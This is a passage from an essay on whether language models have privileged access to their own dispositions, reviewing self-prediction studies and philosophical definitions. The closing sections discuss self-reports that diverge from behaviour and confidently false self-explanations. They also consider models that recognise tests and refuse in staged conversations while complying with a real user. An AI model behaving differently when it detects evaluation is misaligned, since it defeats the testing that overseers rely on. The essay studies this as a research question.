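Each model made a decision, such as whether a patient probably had heart disease, and explained it. A second model then had to predict what the first would decide about a similar patient, both with and without seeing the explanation. The researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

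*gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)*

For example, if the predictions were 70% accurate without the explanation and 79% accurate with it, accuracy would have risen by 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, a gain of 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to about 37%, so every model's explanations were informative on average.

To see whether this depended on self-knowledge, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a different family's model that had made the same decision. The model's own explanations produced a larger gain in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. They read this as evidence of privileged access. But the other models' explanations still produced 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of it can't have come from anything only the model itself could report. The comparison also left out each model's close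 relatives, whose explanations might have been just as good.

Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue and said it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so anyone who had relied on that principle would have made the wrong prediction.

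In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected less artificial examples by looking for odd behaviour in response to real users' requests. In one, the model Gemma described code that picks a random whole number from 2 to 11, but in 26 of 30 replies it gave the range as 2 to 9. When the researchers renamed two quantities in the code from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made this mistake in only 1 of 30 replies, so the misleading names had apparently caused it.

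Karvonen and colleagues trained models on many questions about whether a change like this would affect their own answers. The models became considerably better at predicting this, even in kinds of cases that the training had not covered. But when the researchers trained two small models on the same questions about one of them, that model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other did. This was true whichever model the questions were about. Larger models might still have an advantage, since GPT-3.5's weak result suggests that self-prediction requires some general ability.

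| Study | What the model had to report | Result for its own report | Result for the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | A simple feature of Llama's answer | 48.5% correct | 31.8% correct (GPT-4o trained on Llama) |
| Binder and colleagues | Whether Llama would give in to a hint or challenge | 74.5% correct | 76.5% correct (GPT-4o trained on Llama) |
| Mayne and colleagues | Why a GPT-5 model made a decision | 35.9% gain | 31.7% gain (other models' explanations) |
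| Blandfort and Pawar | How often it would behave in a certain way | 0.24 correlation | 0.28 correlation (same question about AI agents in general) |

The clearest advantages in these figures concern a single answer or decision. Blandfort and Pawar suggest this is because a model computes a particular answer when it processes a prompt, so training may teach it to report a feature of that computation. How often it would give in across many situations depends on what its weights would do in all of them, and no single computation contains that information. This is only their interpretation, but it closely resembles the difference between knowing an occurrent judgment and knowing a standing disposition.

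### Copies and staged situations

Peterson defined privileged access for people, so applying his definition to a language model takes some interpretation. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) also starts from the philosophical notion, using a person's knowledge of her own hunger as its example. But a person has only one brain, whereas a company can run thousands of exact copies of a model at once.

Suppose that a copy of a model in one conversation simulates its own response and discovers that it would refuse to write fake reviews. A copy in another conversation has the same weights, so it can run the same simulation and learn the same fact about the first copy. If each copy is a separate individual, the method is not uniquely first-personal. The woman's sister could also imagine making the decision about the wallet, but she might lack the woman's reckless streak, whereas copies of a model don't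 differ in this way.

One could answer that the individual is the model and that all its copies are the same individual. Simulation would then be unavailable to *different* models, which is roughly what Binder and colleagues tested. But it would still be available to the developers, who have the weights and can run any part of the computation. If they have published the weights, it would also be available to anyone with a powerful enough computer. This is like the case of the surgeon's patient whose scanner detects Carson's thirst. Peterson could set such cases aside by counting only situations that might easily have come about, but companies copy models every day.

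Strict exclusiveness therefore seems to fail for a model's dispositions, however we count the copies. Researchers usually mean something weaker by privileged access. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the privileged access hypothesis is that a model can access information about its own workings that outsiders can't reliably recover just by studying its behaviour. This could be true even if a copy or an engineer could get the same information by running the model.

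An observer can also skip the simulation by asking the model to write fake reviews and reading the reply. This method differs from the model's own, so it doesn't show that observers share the model's method, but it does make the model's method less valuable. Binder and colleagues admit that their tasks have no practical use because one could always run the model on the prompt and read the output.

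In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), Song, Lederman and colleagues define introspection as requiring privileged access. On their definition, a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan had proposed a looser definition in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), which requires only that the internal state help cause an accurate report of it. Song and colleagues object that, by this definition, a patient who reads his temperature off a thermometer would be introspecting, although anyone else in the room could read it too.

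Researchers tested whether models have privileged access to their own "temperature", a setting that controls how often a model chooses less likely words. Four models each wrote a sentence and then judged whether their temperature was high or low. When asked to write a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always judged their temperature to be high, whatever the setting. When asked for a factual one, they judged it to be low. They were also no better at judging the temperature behind their own sentences than other models that only read them. The models were apparently judging the style of the sentence, which any reader can do.

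The same definition can be applied to a model's statement that it would refuse a request. If the request is short, making it takes about as much computation as asking the model to predict its response, and is more reliable, so even a correct prediction would not count as introspection. If a task would take an AI agent several hours, asking for a prediction would take far less computation than running the task. But Binder and colleagues' models failed to predict their own behavior when the outputs were long.

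The models also fail to meet the condition on security. Even after training, Llama was wrong more than half the time when asked about a short answer it would give. If a future model were right 99.9% of the time, its reports would be highly secure by an externalist standard, but its copies could still reach the same conclusions in the same way.

### Reliable reports without privileged access

People often trust a report without assuming that its source has privileged access. A doctor may rely on what a patient says about his diet because the patient has kept a careful food diary, even though his wife could have read it out just as well. Similarly, training made Karvonen and colleagues' models better at predicting their own behaviour, and those predictions are just as useful even though another model could have learned to make them.

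A model could also consult an actual record of its behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar found that models predicted themselves better when shown how they had behaved in other cases, although a separate model shown the same record predicted them better still. They suggest that a system able to look up its past behaviour might describe itself accurately without any introspection. The woman used her memory of the purse in the same way.

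Some models can describe dispositions that researchers have trained into them. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to behave in particular ways, such as making risky choices. According to *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), the models could then describe these tendencies when asked. One that had learned to write insecure code could say that its code was insecure. Song and colleagues, in their paper on knowledge of language, suggest that the models' earlier training text may already have linked such code with such descriptions. If so, the model's report would be true but not privileged, because it would rest on a public association.

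*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett 2025) tested whether language models can report the factors behind their decisions. The models had learned to give certain weights to the features of the options they chose between, as someone choosing a flat might care twice as much about the rent as about the view. They could report these weights accurately, and further training made their reports more accurate, including reports about other decisions. Gertler thinks that people cannot use a first-personal method to detect some of the factors that would shape their behaviour. These models could at least report some of the factors that shaped theirs, and the researchers could check the reports against a record of what the models had learned.

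Training a model to report on itself can change the dispositions it reports. When Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour, the models got better at the specific predictions they were trained to make, but they also began to behave differently, so their reports partly described their earlier behaviour. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) examines when reports track such changes. In one small model, reports tracked the changes if at least 70% of the answers it was trained on matched its behaviour at that point in training. At 60% or below, the model's explanations matched neither its new behaviour nor its old behaviour.

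Training can also teach a model to say "I would refuse" without making it refuse. The texts a model learns from contain many descriptions of AI assistants turning down improper requests, and developers may reward it for sounding responsible. Blandfort and Pawar point out that the usual training does not reward a model for keeping track of its own tendencies. What the model says about itself and what it does may then have separate causes, like the "two sets of books" that Stich imagined in a human mind. Even when Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their behaviour in their own words, the explanations included confident, specific claims that were often false, and these misled the stronger models that relied on them.

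Developers have acknowledged part of the problem in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Mayne and colleagues quote Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which states that the company had no viable dedicated way to evaluate whether the model's stated reasoning was faithful to its real reasoning. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the cards for that model and the later Claude Mythos 5 also describe attempts to examine the models' internal workings directly, for instance to see whether a model suspected it was being tested without saying so. The cards mostly hedge these findings because nobody can check them independently. When Karvonen and colleagues tried three tools of this kind on questions with known answers, none improved predictions of what a model would do.

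### Checking "I would refuse"

Suppose a website's engineers want to rely on a model's statement that it would refuse to write fake reviews. They could first ask the same model what a capable AI assistant would do. If it gives the same answer, its statement about itself gives them no reason to expect it to behave differently from other assistants. They could also ask a closely related model to predict the first model's behaviour. If those predictions are as accurate as the first model's own, the first model's statement may still be useful, but not because the model is reporting on itself.

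One correct answer would show little, because a model that always answers "I would refuse" will often be right. The engineers should therefore use a range of requests, including some the model would grant and some on which similar models disagree. They should also let it answer "it depends" and repeat the test after each update. If the model's predictions change when its behaviour does, they are probably tracking the behaviour. A model that always predicts refusal, like the Llama model that predicted a rate of 0% in every subject, fails this test even if it usually refuses.

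The engineers will learn most by asking the model for fake reviews. If it refuses in all of 100 separate conversations, they can be 95% confident that it complies with less than about 3% of such requests. This is much better evidence than the model's report about itself, but the model might still write as many as 3,000 fake reviews in 100,000 requests. The engineers also learn little about how it would respond to a shopkeeper who asks in a different way, perhaps by requesting "sample testimonials" for an unfinished website.

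Sometimes the engineers can't stage the situation because it would take too long or do real harm. They might then trust the model's prediction if the model had accurately predicted its behavior in similar situations that they could stage. But they would need good reasons to think the situations were similar in the relevant ways, since neither Binder and colleagues nor Blandfort and Pawar found that training in self-prediction carried over broadly to new tasks.

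The model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Mayne and colleagues occasionally saw signs that models recognised they were being tested, and Blandfort and Pawar could not rule out that some leading models behaved well because of this. A model might then predict that it would refuse, and refuse in all 100 staged conversations, but write the reviews for a real shopkeeper. Engineers who stage a request, like the woman who imagined finding a wallet, can leave out something that matters, in this case the details that would lead the model to conclude that the shopkeeper is real.
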